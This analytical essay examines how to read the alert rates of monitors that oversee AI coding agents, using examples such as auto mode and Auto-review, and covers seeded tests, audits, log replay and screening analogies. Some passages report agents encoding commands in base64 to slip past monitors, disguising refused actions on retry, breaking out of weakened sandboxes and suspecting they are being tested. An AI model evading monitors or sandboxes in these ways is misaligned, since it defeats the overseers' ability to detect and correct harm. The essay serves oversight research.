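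Another of their figures, 96.1%, is the share of harmful runs in which the reviewer would refuse at least one action. Counting whole runs can credit a monitor for false alarms. If the reviewer refused 0.9% of harmless actions and couldn't recognise harm at all, it would still refuse something in about 60% of runs with 100 reviewed actions.

### One session in ten

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a corporate customer, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure is better evidence that auto mode doesn't slow legitimate tasks than that it does real work. False alarms interrupt at most about 10% of sessions, but, as calculated earlier, they alone would produce that rate if each session contained about 25 checked actions.

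The number of checked actions per session is therefore essential, and the published accounts don't give it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) attributes the 10% to a Gusto team's own analysis of session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Session lengths vary widely among the users Vorwerck interviewed. One Gusto engineer works in bursts of twenty minutes, while an agent at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If Gusto's sessions averaged 100 checked actions, the 0.4% false positive rate from Anthropic's test would produce a block in about a third of them. The observed 10% would then mean that the classifier had a lower false positive rate at Gusto than in the test.

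In the running example only about 2% of triggers are correct, though Gusto's share could be much higher. The engineer who works in short bursts told Vorwerck that the classifier's interventions made sense, but that is one user's experience. Reading the blocks in a random hundred of those sessions would be a much better test of whether the classifier was right to intervene.

### Sessions that Anthropic had already flagged

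Anthropic also compared harm under auto mode with harm under manual approval. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, based on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

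These percentages are closer to precision than to a base rate, because their denominator is flagged sessions. Even if both modes were equally safe, the percentages would differ if the pipeline flagged more harmless sessions in one of them. The table gives an invented example.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
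| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.063% |

Auto mode sessions might get more flags because the agent works longer without stopping. If they got fewer, the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage.

Users also chose which mode to work in. The same Gusto engineer turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes production changes themselves, so manual sessions may include more work where an agent can do serious damage. The gap held at every level of severity, which is some evidence against this explanation, since minor harm is possible in any kind of work. A fairer comparison would randomly assign sessions to the two modes and count serious harm in all of them.

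### When the monitor changes

Changing the model behind a monitor can sharply alter its trigger rate. Yang and colleagues replaced the model in Claude Code's checker, Claude Sonnet 5, with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 and resubmitted recorded actions. Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. As a result, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. A log that separated missing verdicts from reasoned blocks would have revealed the cause.

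Verdicts can also vary between runs of the same model. In three runs on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, Claude Code's usual checker missed 13, 10 and 16. This variation matters little for an average over thousands of actions, but it makes small tests, such as a comparison of two releases on a few dozen cases, much less reliable.

Codex's monitor, Auto-review, seems to have received a faulty update in July 2026. According to the blog post *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, version 0.144.0 gave Auto-review a new prompt on 9 July, and it began to treat ordinary uploads to private code repositories as data theft. OpenAI's 13 July release note, as quoted in the post, says version 0.144.2 restored the earlier policy "after rolling back a prompting regression", a change that had made the prompt worse.

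The quoted note supports the rollback, but the post gives no refusal rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. The post also lists at least ten complaints about false positives between April and July. Many of these are about a different classifier, which screens conversations for signs of hacking, so they aren't a count of Auto-review's mistakes.

A rollback can help an operator identify the cause of a rise in refusals. If refusals rise when a new prompt arrives and fall when the old one returns four days later, a change in the agents' work could explain the pattern only if it began and ended on the same dates. Users install updates on different days, so grouping refusals by version would give a clearer result than grouping them by date. Grouping by version still wouldn't fully isolate the prompt's effect, because the rollback also restored the earlier format of review requests and the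 earlier behaviour of the reviewer's tools.

Developers change monitors deliberately too. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company restored internal access to a long-running model, with a monitor that can pause its sessions. The first version of the monitor was "deliberately conservative", and OpenAI then tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. As with Fable 5's fallbacks, a drop in the trigger rate after such a change would not be evidence that the model was behaving better.

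Such changes quickly make any published figure outdated. Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking in April 2026 and on GPT-5.6 Luna in the version that Yang and colleagues tested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that outside assessments of companies' internal monitoring may become outdated quickly for the same reason.

### Blocked agents try again

Each refusal also affects later ones, because it changes what the agent does next. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains that Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

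Suppose a blocked agent keeps trying until the monitor allows an attempt or blocks it for the third time in a row. If the monitor blocks each retry with probability r, each initial block leads to an average of 1 + r + r² triggers, including the first. As r rises from 0.2 to 0.8, this average rises from 1.24 to 2.44. The trigger count can therefore nearly double even if the agent attempts no more distinct forbidden actions than before. A rise in r might mean that the agent repeats blocked actions more often, or that the monitor has begun to block reasonable alternatives.

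The limit also makes agents look less persistent in the log than they are. When r is 0.8, an agent would produce an average of five triggers per initial block without the limit, about twice as many as the log would show with it. An agent that met one refusal in every six reviews would never reach either of Codex's limits. Operators should therefore record how often the limit stops an agent, as well as the number of refusals.

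User overrides can add to the count. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a refused action, but OpenAI notes that the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again. One disputed action can then count as two refusals.

A successful retry is also ambiguous. The agent may have found a safer method, as it did after 4 of the 7 refusals in the Codex snapshot, or it may have disguised the original action. OpenAI's internal monitoring has found agents encoding commands in base64, a way of rewriting data as ordinary characters, to get around monitors. In both cases the log would contain one refusal followed by an approval, so someone has to compare the refused action with the approved one to tell which happened.

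### What zero can establish

Some published counts are zero. Statisticians often interpret these with the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate of about 0.4%, or about 4% if the ten attempts at each scenario tend to have the same result.

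But the zero provides almost no evidence about the monitor, because the agents resisted nearly all of the attacks by themselves. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which is less than one success per 720 attempts.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about its safeguards, because the model was easier to attack without them. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the sandbox and the reviewer together stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That is well below the 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that OpenAI reports Auto-review catches, but the attacks differed, and the testers used their own browser connection instead of OpenAI's.

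OpenAI also runs a monitor that reads records of its internal coding agents' work, called trajectories, after the agents have acted. In March 2026, the company reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level across tens of millions of trajectories. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts the share that OpenAI escalated for review at 0.001% to 0.01%. A monitor's false positive rate is at most about as high as its trigger rate, so this one wrongly escalates at most about 1 trajectory in 10,000.

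If there were 30 million trajectories, the rule of three would put the rate of top-level alerts below about 1 in 10 million. The limit on harmful trajectories also depends on the share the monitor catches, S. With no alerts, the expected number of top-level cases over such a period is below about 3/S, which is 3 if the monitor catches them all, 6 if it catches half and 30 if it catches a tenth. If agents can reliably hide the most serious behaviour, S is close to zero for those cases and the absence of alerts provides almost no reassurance.

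### From an alert to a person

OpenAI offered some evidence about its monitor's catch rate by reporting that the monitor had flagged all the behaviour that employees independently reported, and some that they had not. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Auto mode's 52 cases have the same weakness, since people had noticed all of them.

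A correct flag helps only if someone acts on it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's internal monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Automated filters and summaries narrow these down, and people read about 50. If the filters chose at random, people would see fewer than 1 in 2,000 attacks, even if the monitor flagged 90% of them. The filters presumably do much better than chance, but their accuracy matters as much as the monitor's.

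The figures also show that comparisons between companies can be misleading. Anthropic's flag rate of 0.1% to 0.2% is at least ten times OpenAI's escalation rate. But the 50 transcripts that people at Anthropic read are at most about 0.0001% of the total, which is at most a tenth of OpenAI's rate. Anthropic's agents look worse than OpenAI's if one counts flags and better if one counts transcripts read by people, but neither comparison measures how often the agents misbehave.

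GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass the later filters and reach a reviewer. It recommends that companies publish the share of agent output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Multiplying these gives a catch rate for the whole process. For example, if a company monitored 99.9% of output, 45% of synthetic attacks reached a reviewer, and reviewers escalated 80% of those, the process would catch about 36% of attacks. Finding no serious cases would then be compatible with about eight real ones, by the same 3/S calculation.

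GovAI also asks companies to report the delay between an attack and its detection, because this kind of monitoring examines actions only after the agent has taken them. Finally, it recommends making synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, since a catch rate measured on crude attacks would not apply to a capable agent trying to avoid detection.

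## Tests that separate a change in the monitor from a change in the agent

A trigger rate can change because of the monitor, the agent, the agent's tasks or the people who respond to the triggers. To find out which changed, an operator can hold some of these constant. For example, testing last month's monitor and this month's on the same harmful actions removes the agent from the comparison. Other tests measure something the trigger count doesn't. The tests differ considerably in the resources they need and in how they can fail.

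### Labelling the triggers

A reviewer can read each trigger and label whether the action was harmful. In the running example, this splits the week's 4,083 triggers into 83 confirmed cases and 4,000 false alarms. Labelling makes an increase in harmful actions easier to detect because it removes the false alarms, which cause nearly all the noise in the total. If harmful actions double, the total rises only to 4,165, or by 1.3 standard deviations, which a Shewhart chart takes about 22 weeks to detect. Confirmed triggers rise from 83 to 166. A count that averages 83 normally varies by about √83, or 9, so this rise is about nine standard deviations and would be obvious in the first week.

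Labels also show when a monitor has become stricter without catching more. If the false positive rate rises from 0.4% to 0.5%, false alarms increase from 4,000 to 5,000 while confirmed triggers stay at 83.

Labels alone can't fully separate more harm from better detection, because the number of confirmed triggers depends on the base rate multiplied by the catch rate. But they can still show that a rise is too large for better detection alone to explain. If a monitor already catches 83 of 100 harmful actions, better detection could raise the count to at most 100, so 166 confirmed triggers must mean more harm. If the catch rate had started at 40%, a better monitor could have doubled the confirmed triggers with no change in the agent. A fall is harder to interpret, since halving either the harm or the catch rate would cut the count from 83 to about 42.

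At five minutes each, reading all 4,083 triggers would take 340 hours a week, the work of about nine full-time reviewers. A random sample of 500 would take 42 hours. It would contain about 10 confirmed cases in an ordinary week and 20 after a doubling, a shift of three standard deviations.

The test also depends on attentive reviewers. Suppose they recognise 17% of real cases at first and 5% later, as Anthropic's testers did early and late in their sessions. Confirmed triggers then fall from about 14 a week to about 8, even though harm doubles. Reviewers can also wrongly confirm false alarms. If the share they confirm rises from 1% to 3% of the 4,000 false alarms, they add 120 cases to the count instead of 40, and that increase would look almost exactly like a doubling of harm.

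### Planting cases with known answers

A seeded test measures the catch rate directly, because the tester knows which cases are harmful. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and industrial inspectors. Airports adopted it as threat image projection, in which software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US aviation regulator's plan to judge security teams this way, with each machine's records copied to disk every three months.

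*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published check on the method. It covers 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The software altered the images of 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected something pressed a button, and the system immediately showed whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examined the image again without the planted threat. Otherwise, staff searched the bag or tested it for explosives.

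Buser and colleagues first asked how many planted images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them and not from luck. Reliability grows with the number of images according to the Spearman–Brown formula, in which a test with reliability r becomes k times as long:

new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

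In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Doubling the number of images would raise reliability to about 0.82, and reaching 0.9 would take 357 images. Four years later, reaching 0.7 took 189 images, and reaching 0.9 would have taken 728, which is more than any screener saw in six months. By then, average scores had risen close to the maximum and screeners differed less from one another.

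An operator with a single monitor needs its catch rate more than a ranking. With about 130 planted harmful actions a week, the three-sigma limits for a catch rate of 83% are ten percentage points above and below it. If the true rate dropped to 73%, the measured rate would fall below the lower limit in about half of the weeks.

Buser and colleagues also compared screeners' scores on planted images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these items, and their odds of success rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their planted-image score. But they scored higher on planted images than on covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of planted threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners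 at an international airport thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic.

The airport's scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell why. Screeners may have improved, or they may have become familiar with the images, since the airport was required to replace only a tenth of its library each year. An AI developer that strengthens a monitor against its own seeded cases faces the same ambiguity. Holding some cases back and comparing the monitor's results on those with its results on the old ones would help resolve it. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends a large library that represents the items screeners need to find.

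Adding threats to real bags measures only the catch rate, so a screener who rejected every bag would score 100%. Buser and colleagues had no usable false positive rate, because screeners also reject bags for oversized liquids and other rule violations. Showing screeners complete images of harmless bags would provide that rate. Operators of AI monitors should similarly plant harmless actions that look suspicious.

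Planted cases can test reviewers as well as monitors. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, mentions a study that used projected threats to show that screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. In the example of the habituated reviewers, planted cases would show that recognition had dropped from 17% to 5%. Dividing the confirmed triggers by these rates gives the true number of harmful triggers, which is about 83 (14/0.17) before the drop and 166 (8.3/0.05) after it. The correction is imprecise when recognition is low. If the 5% came from 100 planted cases, its 95% interval would run from about 1.6% to 11%, and the estimate would range from about 70 harmful triggers to about 500.

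Immediate feedback that a bag contains no planted threat may lead a screener to assume that it contains no threat at all, so Buser and colleagues recommend continuing covert tests as well.

For monitors of AI agents, the measured miss rate can depend heavily on the choice of planted cases. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, tested a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production. They kept the tasks and the setting fixed and varied only how they generated the harmful runs. When they trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, the monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, depending on how far they took the training. Across methods, each at its best setting, the miss rate ranged from 6.4% with optimised prompts to 23.0% with edited transcripts. Some runs were also recognisable as planted, for instance because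 their reasoning mentioned a "side task" that appeared nowhere in the instructions shown to the monitor. Griffin and colleagues conclude that a measured miss rate is informative about real use only if the tester can separately argue that the planted cases represent real attacks well. They regard making that argument convincingly as an open problem, which makes it hard to follow GovAI's advice to make synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

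Unrealistic planted actions are less of a problem for detecting change. If the same actions get a different verdict this month, the monitor has changed. But a fixed set of planted actions can't reveal that the agent's real harmful actions have become harder to recognise. This is a current concern because Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

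### Auditing what the monitor let through

In an audit, the operator looks for harm among the actions that did not trigger the monitor. The results, together with labelled triggers, let the operator solve the mixture equation. In the running example, if harm doubles while the catch rate halves, confirmed triggers stay at 83 but misses rise from 17 to 117.

Finding the misses is the hard part, because there are only 17 among about 996,000 actions. A random sample of 10,000 actions contains 0.17 misses on average, and about 84% of such samples contain none. An operator who finds none can conclude, by the rule of three, that the monitor missed fewer than about 300 that week. With 83 catches, that puts the catch rate above about 22%, a weak guarantee for reading 10,000 actions. To find ten misses, the operator would have to read about 590,000 actions.

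If a monitor outputs scores, the operator can search for misses more efficiently. Monitor A from the earlier example triggers above a score of 2.65. About 12 of its 17 misses score between 2.00 and 2.65, a band that contains only 18,700 actions. If the operator reads 9,000 actions from that band and 1,000 from the other 977,000, the sample should contain about 5.6 misses, over thirty times as many as before.

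The operator must then correct for having looked where harm was likely. Scaling up 5.6 misses in 10,000 actions would give about 560 for the week, when there are really 17. The usual correction divides each miss by its chance of selection:

estimated misses = sum of 1/p over the misses found

Here p is the probability that the sample included that action. In the high-scoring band p is 0.48, so each miss found there counts as about 2.1. Elsewhere p is about 0.001, so each miss counts as 977. The estimate is right on average, but it nearly always comes out too low because the sample usually contains none of the five or so low-scoring misses. In the rare case that it contains one, the estimate jumps by nearly a thousand.

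Weighted sampling therefore measures near-misses well but tells the operator less about harmful actions that the monitor scores low. If auditors find no harm in the 1,000 low-scoring actions they sample, the monitor could still have missed up to about 2,900 harmful actions, compared with 300 under simple random sampling. If an agent has learned to look harmless, its harmful actions would be in this low-scoring group. Auditors can partly make up for this by choosing some actions with information the monitor doesn't use. In auto mode, for example, the classifier isn't given the agent's explanations, so an auditor could search them for signs of trouble.

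The sample should also include actions that skip the monitor, such as the edits to project files that auto mode allows without a check. The auditors are looking for very rare targets, which people often miss, so the operator needs to plant cases in the audit too.

### Replaying logs through old and new monitors

Suppose an operator replaced both the agent and the monitor in the same month, and the trigger rate rose from 0.41% to 0.56%. If the operator kept the logs and the old monitor, they can run both monitors on both agents' logged actions.

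| | Old agent's log | New agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 0.41% | 0.42% |
| New monitor | 0.55% | 0.56% |

Changing the monitor raises the trigger rate by 0.14 percentage points on both the old agent's actions and the new agent's. The monitor therefore accounts for 0.14 points of the 0.15-point rise, and the change from the old agent's log to the new agent's accounts for the other 0.01.

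The change in trigger rate can't always be divided cleanly between the monitor and the agent. If the new monitor had flagged 0.70% of the new agent's actions, switching monitors would have raised the rate by 0.14 points on the old agent's log and 0.28 on the new agent's. The extra 0.14 points would come from the combination of the new monitor and the new agent, perhaps because a new rule targets a kind of command that only the new agent uses often.

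The new agent could be less safe than the old one even if the effect in the agent's column is small. With a million actions in each log, a difference of 0.01 percentage points is well within chance, but the rate would also rise by about that much, from 0.408% to 0.417%, if the new agent proposed twice as many harmful actions. Someone would have to label the triggers to distinguish chance from a real increase in harmful actions.

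The two logs differ in more than the agent. If users began to request more deployments in the same month, that change contributed to the 0.01 points, and the operator would have to compare similar tasks to remove its effect.

Retries cause a subtler problem, because each log reflects the monitor that was running at the time. When a stricter monitor blocks more actions, the agent tries again, adding retries to the log that the old monitor might flag too. Part of the monitor's effect then looks like a change in the agent. The old log lacks whatever the old agent would have done after blocks that only the new monitor would have made. Counting only the first attempt at each goal reduces both distortions. Better still, the operator can run the new monitor silently alongside the old one before switching, so that both judge the same live actions and only the old one affects the agent.

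Recording the old and new verdicts on each case is more useful than comparing totals. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, Apollo Research tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12% of attacks, about 6% would still get through and nearly 2% would be new misses. The totals would show only a fall from 12% to 8%. Someone should read the new misses to see whether the update opened a particular gap.

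Replay could also help explain a recent drop in blocks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin for the earlier classifiers and expected to block some harmless uses. A looser classifier is therefore a likely cause of the drop, but the conversations in the two tests may also have differed. Running both classifiers on the same conversations would measure each effect. Anthropic also maintains that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but only tests on harmful cases can support that claim, because it concerns the catch rate.

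Replay takes little human time, but the operator must store everything the monitor saw, including the user's messages and the state of the files, and must keep the old monitor working. The logs must also be trustworthy, because an agent that could edit its own log could defeat both a replay and an audit. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observes that AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, but argues that developers should treat agents' transcripts as untrusted and protect the systems that record them.

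### Giving successive agents the same tasks

A tester can check for a change in the agent by giving each new version the same tasks and recording what it does, without using the production monitor's verdicts. If the tasks and the method of judging the agent's behavior stay the same, a difference between versions cannot come from a change in case mix or in the monitor.

Anthropic did this with a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. Even 50 scenarios per model would have been enough to detect the drop from 39%. The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% means little, because a gap that small would reach two standard errors only with about 60,000 scenarios per model.

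The main weakness of these tests is that a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. This happened most often in the most important scenarios, such as those about resisting shutdown. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

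Suppose, as an extreme case, that Mythos 5.2 had also suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios and had never broken out when it did. The breakouts, which occurred in 3.1% of all scenarios, would then all have come from the other 4%, and the model would have broken out in 78% of those. The true figure is probably far lower, because AISI used a different test and a model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily behave better. But if suspicion grows from one version to the next, the measured rate could fall even if the agents' behaviour in real work stayed the same.

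Testers can make the tasks harder to recognise as tests by building them from real sessions. They can also compare the results with labelled triggers from ordinary use. If a new agent does much better on the fixed tasks but confirmed triggers per action don't fall, either the tasks no longer represent the work or the monitor has begun to catch more.

### Comparing two monitors without knowing the answers

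Labeling actions takes the most effort in most of these tests. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two imperfect tests can sometimes make labels unnecessary. Suppose two monitors check the same actions. Both monitors may flag an action, or only the first, only the second, or neither. The shares of actions in these four categories add up to 1, so they give three independent numbers. Two groups of actions, say from two departments, give six. There are also six unknowns: each monitor's catch rate and false positive rate, and each department's base rate. The operator can therefore solve for all of them.

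The method works only if the departments have different base rates and each monitor has the same error rates in both. The monitors must also make their mistakes independently. Each must be equally likely to miss a harmful action whether or not the other misses it, and the same must hold for false alarms on harmless actions.

A second monitor is much more useful if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the error rates in the running example, two independent monitors would both flag about 69 of the 100 harmful actions and only 16 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About 81% of these joint flags would be correct, compared with 2% of each monitor's own triggers, and doubling the number of harmful actions would raise the number of joint flags from 85 to 154. But if the second monitor flagged a tenth of the first one's false alarms, because both tend to flag the same kinds of commands,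 there would be 400 joint false alarms and only 15% of joint flags would be correct.

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 96% of the dangerous commands that people also blocked. Estimating its miss rate from that overlap alone would give 4%, but the actual rate was 11%, because the classifier and the people tended to miss the same commands. Two monitors built on similar language models could easily share more misses than a person and a classifier do.

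Adding a third department gives nine numbers for seven unknowns, and a poor fit would suggest that the monitors' error rates differ between departments. The fit would often be good even if the monitors shared blind spots, because independent monitors with other error rates could produce the same results. To check for shared blind spots, the operator still needs some cases with known answers, though fewer than without this method. The method also requires a second monitor to judge every action.

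### Outcomes the monitor does not influence

An operator can also check a rise in triggers against a measure that doesn't depend on the monitor. South Korea's experience with thyroid cancer is a well-known medical example. The national cancer screening programme that the country launched in 1999 did not include thyroid cancer, but cheap ultrasound examinations of the thyroid became widespread. By 2011, the rate of diagnoses was 15 times that of 1993, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*.

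*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* compares diagnoses with deaths. Diagnoses rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 in 2015 as concern about overdiagnosis spread. Deaths did not fluctuate over those years. More intensive screening explains this pattern better than a change in the disease, because deaths should eventually have changed too if the disease had more than doubled and then nearly halved.

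Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Thyroid fine-needle aspiration biopsy positively correlates with increased diagnosis of thyroid cancer* links the rise to the use of biopsies. *A qualitative study of women’s views on overdiagnosis and screening* reports that tumours under a centimetre rose from 6% of those detected in 1962 to 43% in 2009. People with high incomes had more screening and more diagnoses, but people with low incomes had more deaths. For lung cancer and stroke, which the study used for comparison, people with high incomes had fewer cases as well as fewer deaths.

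Many of the extra diagnoses were probably of real, small cancers that would never have caused illness. In the terms used for hospital alarms, these diagnoses were valid but not actionable. Data on deaths alone could not have distinguished them from false positives.

Flat mortality doesn't rule out a real increase in thyroid cancer. Better treatment could have kept deaths from rising, and additional deaths might take many years to appear because the most common type has a ten-year survival rate of 98.6%. *Beyond Overdiagnosis* considers obesity and environmental exposure as possible contributors to the rising rates.

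*Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* followed 434,228 patients and found that mortality was lowest in 2013 and then rose significantly until 2018. The study raises the possibility that doctors were now overlooking high-risk patients, which would mean that the reaction against screening had gone too far. But if the rate is deaths per patient, as the study's breakdown by type of surgery suggests, some of the rise may have occurred because doctors stopped diagnosing harmless tumours, which left fewer patients in the denominator. For example, 400 deaths among 40,000 patients is 1%, while 400 deaths among 22,000 is 1.8%.

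For an AI agent, comparable outcomes might be databases restored from backup or leaked passwords that outsiders report. These are independent of the monitor only if it doesn't intervene. A monitor that blocks actions prevents some of the damage, so incidents also rise if it catches less. In the running example, 17 harmful actions a week get through. That number doubles to 34 if the agent proposes twice as many harmful actions, or if the catch rate drops from 83% to 66%. If only a tenth of the damage is discovered, the operator would see a rise from 1.7 incidents a week to 3.4, which could take months to confirm.

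### Matching causes to measurements

The table shows how each cause should change five measurements when harm is rare. It assumes only one thing has changed, because two changes can cancel each other out. The trigger rate is measured per checked action, and overrides are measured as a share of triggers. The tester sends planted actions straight to the monitor. The same reviewers judge triggers and carry out audits, which also cover actions the monitor didn't check. The last column marks pairs of causes that these measurements cannot distinguish.

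| What changed | Trigger rate | Precision, as judged by reviewers | Monitor's catch rate on planted actions | Misses found by audit | Overrides | Indistinguishable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter monitor | up | down | up, or flat if it catches nothing extra | down, or flat if it catches nothing extra | up | changed case mix, if it catches nothing extra |
| Laxer monitor | down | up | down | up | down | – |
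| Worse agent, same kinds of harm | barely up | up | flat | up | barely down | – |
| Worse agent, harm the monitor can't recognise | flat | flat | flat | up | flat | lost coverage |
| Better agent | barely down | down | flat | down | barely up | habituated reviewers |
| Case mix with more false alarms | up | down | flat | flat | up | stricter monitor that catches nothing extra |
| Habituated reviewers | flat | down | flat | down | barely up | better agent |
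| Lost coverage | flat | flat | flat | up | flat | worse agent, harm the monitor can't recognise |

Each pair of explanations needs one more test to tell them apart. Replaying old logs through the current monitor distinguishes a stricter monitor from a change in the mix of cases, because only a changed monitor gives new verdicts on old actions. Planting harmful cases among the triggers that reviewers read would show whether the reviewers have become habituated or the agent has improved. To find out whether the monitor fails to recognise harmful actions or never receives them, the operator can count the actions that bypass it, or plant harmful actions at the point where the agent acts and check whether they reach the monitor.
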